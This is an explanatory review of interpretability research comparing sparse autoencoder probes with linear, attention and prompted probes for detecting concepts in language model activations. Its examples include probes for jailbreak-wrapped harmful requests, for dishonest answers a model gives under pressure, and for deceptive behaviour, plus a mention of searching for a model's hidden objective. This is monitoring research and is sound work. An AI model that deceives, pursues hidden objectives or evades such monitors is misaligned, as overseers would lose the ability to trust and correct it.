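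The training set had 4,046 examples, combining harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless ones from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Some harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks. Others were embedded in an instruction that made them innocuous, such as a request to count the words in the text. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous instructions, such as repeating the text in capital letters. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words, or the style of the training jailbreaks, should fail on this set.

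The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the shifted data. The team had expected SAE probes to do better there than the linear probe, because a few interpretable latents would not respond to incidental patterns that a linear probe might learn.

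The linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, so another method could hardly have done better. The result is good evidence that linear probes can be robust, and it counts against the prediction that SAE probes would be more robust. But it can't show how SAE probes would do on a shift where linear probes fail. The linear probe also had some indirect help, because the team had used latents to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

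Smith and colleagues suspected that the sparse autoencoders trailed the linear probe partly because the Gemma Scope autoencoders had not been trained on the chat model's conversations, and so might lack latents for features that matter mainly in chat. Further training on such conversations closed about half of the gap. Training new autoencoders entirely on chat data worked no better, and adding the task's own prompts to the training data made no significant difference. Even after the extra training, a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.039 lower on the shifted data than one trained on the originals, so some of the remaining gap reflects information lost in reconstruction.

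Kantamneni and colleagues tested the effect of autoencoder quality by comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, newer designs gave slightly better SAE probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. In their main experiments, dictionary size hardly mattered, while autoencoders with more active latents per token gave better probes. Better autoencoders can evidently help, but neither group found an improvement large enough to overturn the result.

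After these experiments, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also cited negative results from other groups on steering and on removing knowledge from models, as well as work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. They argued that a major advance in interpretability should have produced clear wins over simple methods more easily than sparse autoencoders had. They still planned to use sparse autoencoders for tasks such as investigating unexplained behaviour.

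### Testing latents on their own descriptions

An autoencoder may have no latent for "harmful intent" or "front-page headline", since people chose those concepts without checking which latents it had. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead took its concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two layers in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o mini then wrote texts that expressed each concept.

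The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. The test set also contained hard negatives, texts that use a related word in a different sense. For "mentions tennis", a hard negative might be a text about a court of law. Each method scored every token, and a text's score was its highest token score.

In *AxBench*, difference-of-means probes were among the best detectors, while sparse autoencoders were "not competitive". The objection about layer choice is weaker here, because every concept came from a latent at the layer being tested. *AxBench* also ranked sparse autoencoders low on steering, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that conclusion.

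But the detection result depends on the descriptions as well as the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If the latent were tested on how well it detected researchers' names, it would score badly despite being a good detector of Italian subjects. *AxBench* is therefore most informative for someone who plans to search a dictionary by description and use the latent unchanged. For that purpose, collecting 144 examples and taking the difference between two averages works better.

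*AxBench* is also open to the objection that a labelled test favours the method trained on labels. This objection is weaker for the other two studies, because their SAE probes used the same labels as the linear probes. If labels explained the whole difference, SAE probes should have improved relative to linear probes as labels became scarce, but on average they gave no benefit even then.

Still, a dictionary that does worse on a labelled task is not necessarily wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. They suggest repeating the comparison on small models trained to play board games, where researchers know more about the true features.

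### Using every token

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported the most encouraging earlier result for SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value in the prompt (max-pooling). These probes matched or slightly outperformed classifiers on raw activations on several sets of synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people.

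The SAE probe's largest reported advantage was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. In the later study of 113 datasets, by contrast, SAE probes did poorly on some of the translated texts. One difference is that the Anthropic autoencoder was trained mostly on biology data, which suited it to this task. The researchers asked readers to treat the findings as preliminary and noted that raw activations might be preferable where performance matters most.

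Kantamneni and colleagues thought a weak baseline might explain the advantage. The Anthropic team had max-pooled both the latents and the raw activations, taking the highest value of each latent or coordinate across the prompt. This makes sense for latents, which may each track one feature. But a single coordinate of the raw activations usually mixes many features, and Kantamneni and colleagues found in their tests that max-pooling coordinates worked poorly.

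They built a stronger baseline with two learned vectors, q and v. If xₜ is the activation at token t, the probe's score for a text is

score = Σₜ wₜ (v · xₜ), with wₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ).

The vector v reads the concept at each token, and q determines each token's weight wₜ, with the weights adding up to 1. This attention probe can give almost all the weight to one informative word, such as "Wimbledon" in a text that mentions tennis, without using a dictionary.

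The choice of baseline changed the result considerably on 60 randomly selected datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the last-token baseline 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling over the whole text raised their win rate to 19.6%. The win rate fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the attention probe and validation data decided which version each side used. More than half of the wins with max-pooling had therefore depended on comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also examined another group's positive result, which used a single-token baseline and reduced each latent to "active" or "inactive". They found that this reduction made SAE probes worse in their own experiments.

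Pooling helps only when the evidence is spread across a text. Smith and colleagues found that it did little to improve detection of harmful intent, probably because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that ends the user's turn.

OpenAI's comparison, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, is more favourable to sparse autoencoders. It used a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents, trained without data chosen for the tasks. The four tasks were detecting harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews, and factual errors in the model's own answers. By Tillman and Mossing's summary, SAE probes beat ordinary linear probes on most of these tasks. The best SAE probes took each latent's maximum value over the whole text, then used the 1,000 most informative latents. For harassment, probes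 using 10 latents were competitive when they had the most training data.

The exception was film reviews, where max-pooled SAE probes trained on few labels did worse than last-token probes. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better than the pooled one. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already carried most of the sentiment and the other tokens added mainly noise. The study did not include an attention probe, so its results don't separate the benefit of the autoencoder from the benefit of reading more tokens. In two of four comparisons on texts in different languages or formats from the training texts, SAE probes did worse than linear probes that had scored the same on familiar data.

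### Asking the model directly

A language model can also act as its own detector. In the OpenAI experiments, GPT-4o received a passage and a question, such as whether the passage contained violence. The score was the difference between the values the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. This method needs no labelled examples, but the model has to process an additional prompt for each check, while an ordinary probe can use activations the model has already computed.

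Tillman and Mossing then combined the two approaches in what they call prompted probing. They put the question after the passage and trained a linear probe on the activation at the final token, just before the model would answer. They say this might help because the question leads the model to collect relevant information from earlier in the text and concentrate it at that token.

Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, but with enough labels every kind of probe could beat it. The difference was particularly large for factual errors. On short questions selected because GPT-4o found them difficult, even ordinary probes were much better than direct questions at predicting which of the model's answers were correct. Prompted probes usually needed the fewest labels. With many labels, max-pooled SAE probes caught up, although combining an SAE probe with the prompt added little. On unfamiliar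 languages and formats, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary linear probes in all four comparisons.

Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probes when the extra computation is acceptable, and otherwise SAE probes if an autoencoder is available. The ranking of direct questions may not hold for other models or prompts. They spent little effort on the wording and did not let the model reason before answering, so they consider their estimates of how well direct questioning performs pessimistic. They did not include fine-tuning in the experiments, but they report informally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods for harassment and violence.

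### Training on a handful of positive examples

Researchers who monitor a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of normal examples and only two or three of the misbehaviour. In the tests on 113 datasets, the scarce-data tests reduced both classes together, and the imbalanced tests never went below 5% positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied the more extreme case in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

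Tyagi and Heimersheim trained linear, attention and SAE probes on two tasks, along with a simple method that compares each activation with the average of each class. The first task was to detect spam emails from activations in Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negative examples. The second was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in most of the earlier comparisons, with 340 negative examples. The model first answered a neutral question, which showed that it knew the right answer, and then received a second prompt that pressed it to give a wrong one.

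With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives instead of an equal number of each class raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared. Probing can therefore still be useful when positives are scarce, but these averages combine several kinds of probe, so they don't show that SAE probes handle the scarcity better than linear ones.

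The SAE probes also had a weaker inductive bias than the sparsest probes in earlier work, because each could use 1,024 latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim chose this number to give the SAE probes a strong chance, since probes using more latents had done better in the study of 113 datasets. As in that study, a larger dictionary did not help. On spam, an autoencoder with about 262,000 latents and fewer of them active did worse than one with about 16,000.

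SAE probes did stand out in one test, in which GPT-4o mini wrote additional spam emails modelled on the few real ones. They kept improving even with 10 or 20 times the original number of positives, while the gains for linear probes tapered off and the method based on class averages got worse. Averaged over the five best probes, doubling the positives with synthetic emails worked best and helped about as much as doubling them with real emails.

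Tyagi and Heimersheim also trained probes on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on the larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven. Extra negatives helped less reliably on new kinds of text. When probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails had to find spam in text messages, extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 compared with training on balanced classes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal messages, they lowered recall by 0.031, so the probes missed slightly more spam.

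## What can a probe detect that a sparse autoencoder misses?

A linear probe is trained on labels for a particular concept, whereas an autoencoder's training doesn't specifically reward giving that concept its own latent. A probe can therefore detect some concepts that no single latent tracks. Sometimes the autoencoder has lost the information. In other cases the latents still contain it, but it is spread across so many of them that no small group can detect the concept well.

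### Concepts spread over many latents

Suppose a researcher wants to detect texts about sport, and the dictionary has no latent for sport in general. It has 20 latents for individual sports, each active on a different 5% of the sports texts and on nothing else. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.05 / (1 + 0.05) = 0.095.

One of the 20 latents alone has an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than guessing, although it produces no false positives. Ten of the latents together have a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Sixteen have an F1 of 0.89, and only all 20 together reach an F1 of 1.

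A dense probe can use the whole activation, so it can combine all 20 sports in one vector. If bᵢ is the vector that reads sport i, the sum b₁ + b₂ + … + b₂₀ gives 1 for every sports text and 0 for the others. The sum also amplifies noise. If the 20 vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √20, or about 4.5, times as long as each of them. But the representation vectors of different sports probably share a component, and a probe that reads this component avoids most of the extra noise.

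Finding the right latents also requires labels. With only ten sports texts in the training set, about 8 of the 20 latents would be active on at least one of them. An SAE probe that used those 8 would have a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57 on new texts. A dense probe could recognise sports that were missing from the training set if the sports share a component, but otherwise it would do no better. This may be one reason SAE probes did not gain the expected advantage when labels were scarce.

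Harmful intent seems to be a concept of this kind. In the jailbreak experiments by Smith and colleagues, an SAE probe needed about 20 latents to fit the training data. Giving the SAE probe more latents would help, but it would then need more labels and be harder to interpret, and sparsity was supposed to improve both.

### Splitting and absorption

The pressure towards sparsity partly explains why a dictionary would have 20 latents for individual sports and none for sport in general. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using a concept whose true value is always known, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and trained a logistic regression for each letter on the activations at the word itself. They then looked for the matching latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and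 65,000 latents.

For each letter, one or a few latents had encoder vectors with clearly higher cosine similarity to the probe vector than the rest. But no autoencoder matched the probes' F1. The letter latents had high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token, and the reverse when many were active.

One cause is feature splitting, in which a feature that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, one autoencoder had separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A large enough dictionary can have a latent that combines a feature with a detail, and activating this one latent is sparser than activating separate latents for the feature and the detail. To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues added latents to an SAE probe one at a time and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE*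 (2026) uses the same test but also requires a latent to have an F1 above 0.4 before it counts as representing the letter. A split between "l" and "L" is easy to repair because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

Absorption is harder to notice. It resembles the earlier tennis example, in which a latent for cheerful tennis texts lowered the total penalty and left the tennis latent inactive on those texts. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular representation vectors a_S and a_short of length 1. The word "short" has both features, so a single latent whose decoder vector points along a_S + a_short can reconstruct its activation. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short". This happens if its encoder vector is a_S − a_short, which has a dot product of 1 with the activation of an ordinary S word and 0 with that of "short". The latent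 then seems to mean "starts with S" but skips the word "short".

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a hierarchy, where one feature occurs only with another. They also produced it in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only with the first, the first latent was inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder vector became the sum of both features. The other two latents remained correct.

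In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, a latent for words beginning with S had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active as the main latent is on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues found that removing this latent from the activation greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. If they first removed the part of its decoder vector along the probe vector, removing the latent no longer had this effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the letter information that the model was using, in place of the main latent.

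A linear probe is unaffected because the activation still contains a_S. An SAE probe can compensate by including the "short" latent, but it may need another latent for each absorbed word, which makes the concept another union, like sport.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. It was more frequent in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They counted a case only if all the main letter latents were completely inactive, the probe was correct, and one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. This rule misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, so the true rate is probably higher. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token.

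### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Even if width makes absorption worse, shrinking the dictionary can cause another problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that when a dictionary is too small, its latents mix in pieces of features that have no latent of their own. This effect, called hedging, results from the reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty.

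One of their toy settings is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose 30% of texts mention tennis but not the Wimbledon tournament, 10% mention both, and the rest mention neither. The vectors representing tennis and Wimbledon are perpendicular and have length 1. The autoencoder has one latent, with the same vector for encoding and decoding. If this vector points exactly along tennis, the reconstruction misses Wimbledon in 10% of texts, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best vector is 0.96 times tennis plus 0.29 times Wimbledon, which represents both features imperfectly but lowers the error to 0.07.

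A hedged latent can produce false positives. This latent would have a value of 0.29 on texts that mention Wimbledon only as a district of London. A tennis probe trained on the same activations could learn to ignore the Wimbledon direction.

A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent hedging when one feature implied the other. It helped when the two features were weakly and positively correlated, because mixing them makes the latent active more often, which the penalty discourages. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty had no effect. When the autoencoder had a latent for each of the two correlated features, it learned both correctly.

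To look for hedging in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued the training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained with 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder vector lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

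A matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. For example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on. If a general latent in an inner dictionary fails to fire, more specific latents outside that dictionary can't compensate, because the inner reconstruction doesn't include them. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which makes hedging worse.

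Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner levels less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder vector and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can partly cancel. In a toy example, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one gave better results on splitting and sparse probing than either the ordinary or the standard matryoshka design, although one related measure was better with higher weights. Both problems remained, and no single setting can balance them for every feature.

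Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is a core reason why autoencoders do worse than supervised methods. If hedging were the only reason, wider dictionaries should produce clearly better SAE probes, and they did not in the study of 113 datasets. But increased absorption could have offset the benefit of reduced hedging.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the examples so far, the reconstruction still contains most of the information about the concept. An autoencoder can also lose it. If e is the difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, a probe's reading splits into two parts:

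b · x = b · x̂ + b · e

The first part is a weighted sum of the latent values plus a constant, so an SAE probe with access to every latent could reproduce it. A classifier that takes only latents as input has no access to the second part. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on reconstructions scored lower, which is evidence that this missing part matters.

Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. We would expect the error to be predictable if the dictionary lacks some linear features. If a feature with representation vector aᵢ has no latent, the error contains aᵢ times the feature's value, and a linear probe may be able to read that value from x. Shrinkage of the latent values would also make the error predictable,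 so missing features may not account for all of the predictable part.

A larger dictionary may not recover much of the missing information. Engels and Smith found that larger autoencoders mostly performed poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. They also cite Gao and colleagues' finding that reconstruction error falls towards a constant above zero as the number of latents grows.

A dictionary can reconstruct its inputs well on average yet miss most of the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same team as the study of 113 datasets, also cautions that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

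A feature's frequency helps to determine whether it gets a latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe a simple model in which every feature is either absent or present with a value of 1. If feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of activations, leaving it out costs pᵢ on average, while representing it with its own latent costs λpᵢ in sparsity penalty. The latent therefore saves

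pᵢ(1 − λ),

and a dictionary with N latents should represent the N most common features. With λ = 0.1, a feature that occurs once in 1,000 tokens saves 0.0009, and one that occurs once in 10 million saves a ten-thousandth of that. A probe does not have this problem, because the researcher can collect examples until half of the training set contains the concept, however rare it is in ordinary text.

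Autoencoders trained on specialised text should therefore have latents for concepts that are rare elsewhere. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tested this with clinical text and Gemma-2-9B. The specialised autoencoders had smaller errors than the general Gemma Scope ones, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable, which suggests they had learned linear features that the general dictionaries lacked. This also fits the improvement Smith and colleagues got from further training on chat data. But choosing a domain in advance gives up some of the generality that makes a dictionary attractive.

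### Latents that respond to length

Some latents are wasted because of how the encoder scores them. An ordinary encoder takes the dot product of the activation x and an encoder vector w, which equals ‖x‖‖w‖cos(x, w), so a long activation can get a high score even if its direction matches w poorly. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this is the wrong measure for most modern language models, which rescale the activation to a standard length before each component uses it. When they swapped the directions of two tokens' activations, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

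Their cosine-scored autoencoder uses

score = c‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + t,

where training sets the exponent a and the constants c and t. With a = 1 this is the usual dot product, and with a = 0 length has no effect. Suppose one activation has a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.1 with w, while another has a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.4. Leaving out the constants, the dot product gives the first a score of 10 and the second a score of 8. With a = 0.26, the value reached in training when all latents shared one exponent, the scores are 0.33 and 0.87. This matters under a TopK or BatchTopK rule, because latents compete for a limited number of places. Latents that rarely win a place receive little training and may never come to represent anything useful.

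Naihin and Stambler compared the two designs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 65,536 latents and eight classification tasks. Both explained about 77% of the variance. The average accuracy of the best single latent was 0.667 with the ordinary encoder, 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 with a separate exponent for each latent. Most of the gain came from latents with no counterpart in the ordinary dictionary. The ordinary dictionary also had unmatched latents, which were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest. This suggests that they detected length more than content.

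The gain was largest for identifying languages and computer code, but was still about 9 percentage points without those tasks. The ordinary encoder did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points, perhaps because length carries information about sentiment. The gain shrank to 9.4 points when probes could use five latents, as one would expect if the ordinary dictionary spread some of the concepts over several latents.

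The ordinary autoencoder has a serious fault that does not show up in the equal reconstruction scores. On the longest quarter of activations, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. An independently trained autoencoder had the same fault, so it was not just an accident of one training run. However, the improvement could be smaller when measured against an ordinary autoencoder without this fault.

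Encoders are also limited by computing all their scores in a single pass. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes matching pursuit as an alternative, which picks the best-matching dictionary vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. In the earlier colour example, with 1 unit of red and 0.2 of green, a single pass missed the green. Matching pursuit would first subtract 0.9 of red, leaving (0, 0.173), and then find 0.15 of green. However, better inference with an existing dictionary may not help much. Engels and Smith tried a related method, gradient pursuit, and it only very slightly reduced the part of the error that is not linearly predictable.

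### Features shaped like curves

A single direction describes some features poorly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations in Llama-3.1-8B and found the days of the week arranged in a cycle, as earlier researchers had in other models. They also found curved arrangements for colours, ages and temperatures. Mathematicians call such smooth curves and surfaces manifolds. Gradually moving an activation from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the arrangement affects those predictions.

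Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, and a day at angle θ contributes

cos θ · u + sin θ · v

to the activation, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A linear probe with two outputs, trained to predict cos θ and sin θ, recovers the day's position on the circle. One output is not enough. If Monday is at angle 0, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, and only the sine distinguishes them. The researcher has to suspect that the concept is circular in order to choose these targets.

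An autoencoder can cover the circle with four latents, pointing along u, −u, v and −v. It needs both signs because latent values can't be negative. A point halfway between u and v needs two latents with a value of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41, while a single latent pointing directly at it needs a value of only 1. The penalty therefore favors adding latents until each one covers a short arc of the circle, which researchers call tiling. Michaud and colleagues observed this in autoencoders trained on points from a circle, where the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

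Tiling doesn't necessarily destroy information. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must also preserve their geometry. But no single latent contains the order of the days, and a researcher who inspects the latents separately might take them for seven unrelated features. Tiling can even make some features easier to detect. If the circle is centred on zero, no single linear probe can detect "mentions any weekday", because the seven vectors surround the activation of a text that mentions none. The sum of the latents that tile the circle would detect it.

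In experiments with artificial manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found three outcomes, depending on how many latents could be active at once. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents acts as coordinates for the whole manifold. In shattering, separate latents cover separate pieces, and in dilution, many latents cover overlapping pieces of different sizes. Capture worked best with about four active latents, and autoencoders on real language models mostly showed dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, gives temperature as an example. One latent responds to cold weather and its effects, another to extreme heat, and neither represents the whole scale. A linear probe for temperature could combine them, although a strongly curved scale might need more than one output.

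Tiling could also leave fewer latents for rare features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, extra latents keep reducing the loss on common manifolds, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

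For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many latents would represent only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and a dictionary of 100 million latents represented just 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real autoencoders. When the points in their experiments also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from additional latents and did not tile the manifold.

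After training, a researcher can try to group the latents that capture parts of the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues recorded which latents were active together and which tended not to be, fitted a statistical model of these pairwise relationships, and used it to group the latents. On artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered known manifolds and found new ones without labels. They still consider the method unreliable because some latents respond to several unrelated things. Goodfire is developing autoencoder designs intended to find manifolds directly.

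### A test on neutrino data

In a language model, it is hard to tell whether a concept is missing from the latents or spread across them, partly because many concepts have no exact value. The distinction can be easier to make in physics, where many quantities do. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, a model that estimates where a neutrino came from, using the sequence of light pulses recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The data were simulated, so the true direction of each neutrino was known.

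PolarBERT condenses each event into a vector of 256 numbers. The main autoencoder had 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active per event, and explained 99.4% of the variance in these vectors. Replacing the vectors with their reconstructions changed the predicted directions by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees for replacing every vector with the average vector.

A linear probe could distinguish the quarter of events with PolarBERT's largest angular errors from the quarter with its smallest, with an AUROC of 0.925. No single sparse autoencoder latent passed validation for this task, but the two methods were tested differently. A latent had to keep its AUROC after the researchers matched events on properties such as brightness and number of pulses, while the probe only had to work on new events. Some latents may therefore have predicted the error to some degree and still failed.

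The probe was also far more useful for selecting good events. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues kept the 20% of events the probe scored as most reliable, the median error was 3.4 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected by total brightness, the best single detector measurement. The autoencoder's clearest latent responded to bright events with little noise, but it was active on only about 14% of events, so it could not rank the rest.

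Further tests on the shape of the events help locate the missing information. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in each property that a linear model predicts on new events.

| Property of the event | Probe on the activation | Probe on all latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
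| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge in a few sensors | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the latents together contain as much linearly readable information as the activation, but it is spread over dozens or hundreds of them. For the concentration of charge, the latents lack some of the information, even though the reconstruction is nearly perfect. The numbers in the last column are upper limits, because the selection method added latents step by step and might have overlooked a smaller set.

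Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the angular error from the same vector, then removed latents from its input. Removing the latent for bright, clean events raised the sum of the predicted error and one degree by a factor of about 1.4. Removing a family of 194 latents that tended to be less active on noisier events raised this sum by a factor of about 2.2. So the network was using information from many latents that were too weak to pass validation on their own.

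The choice of layer also mattered. At the last layer, the best latent for an event's depth in the ice had an AUROC of 0.598, and none passed validation. In an autoencoder trained on layer 2, a single latent detected depth with an AUROC of 0.986.

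## What can a sparse autoencoder reveal that a probe cannot?

A researcher can train a probe only for a concept she has already thought of and can label. A sparse autoencoder gives her a dictionary of latents before she has named any concept, and she can search it for latents that distinguish, for example, popular headlines from unpopular ones. Such searches have produced new findings, especially about large collections of text. But in some tests a simpler tool produced the same finding, and in a recent search for a model's hidden objective, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

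### What a probe's success leaves open

A probe can score well for the wrong reasons, even if its labels are correct. For example, a flexible classifier may learn the task itself and use the activations only to tell the inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". To build the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If the draw makes "tennis" a past-tense verb, then "past-tense verb" is the correct answer for "tennis" in every sentence. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess at words that were missing from the training data.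 Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

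All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network can memorise random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

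Control tasks rest on the assumption that the activations can't contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which uses prompts to read properties out of a model, reached 74% accuracy on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word contain enough information for a probe to learn the tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations. This number also reflects how hard the labels are to learn.

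A probe may also detect a property that merely accompanies the concept. High selectivity doesn't rule this out, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the activations encode the target property. If all the tennis texts in a sample came from one newspaper, a probe that detected the newspaper's style would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

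A researcher has to suspect a particular shortcut to design a control for it. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's reasoning would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often than later ones, so the probes could have relied on position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. These controls could still use position but nothing else. The real probes had a higher AUROC in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

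Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes stayed near 50%. Parity was clearly readable, but testing whether the network relies on it requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### Shortcuts and wrong labels

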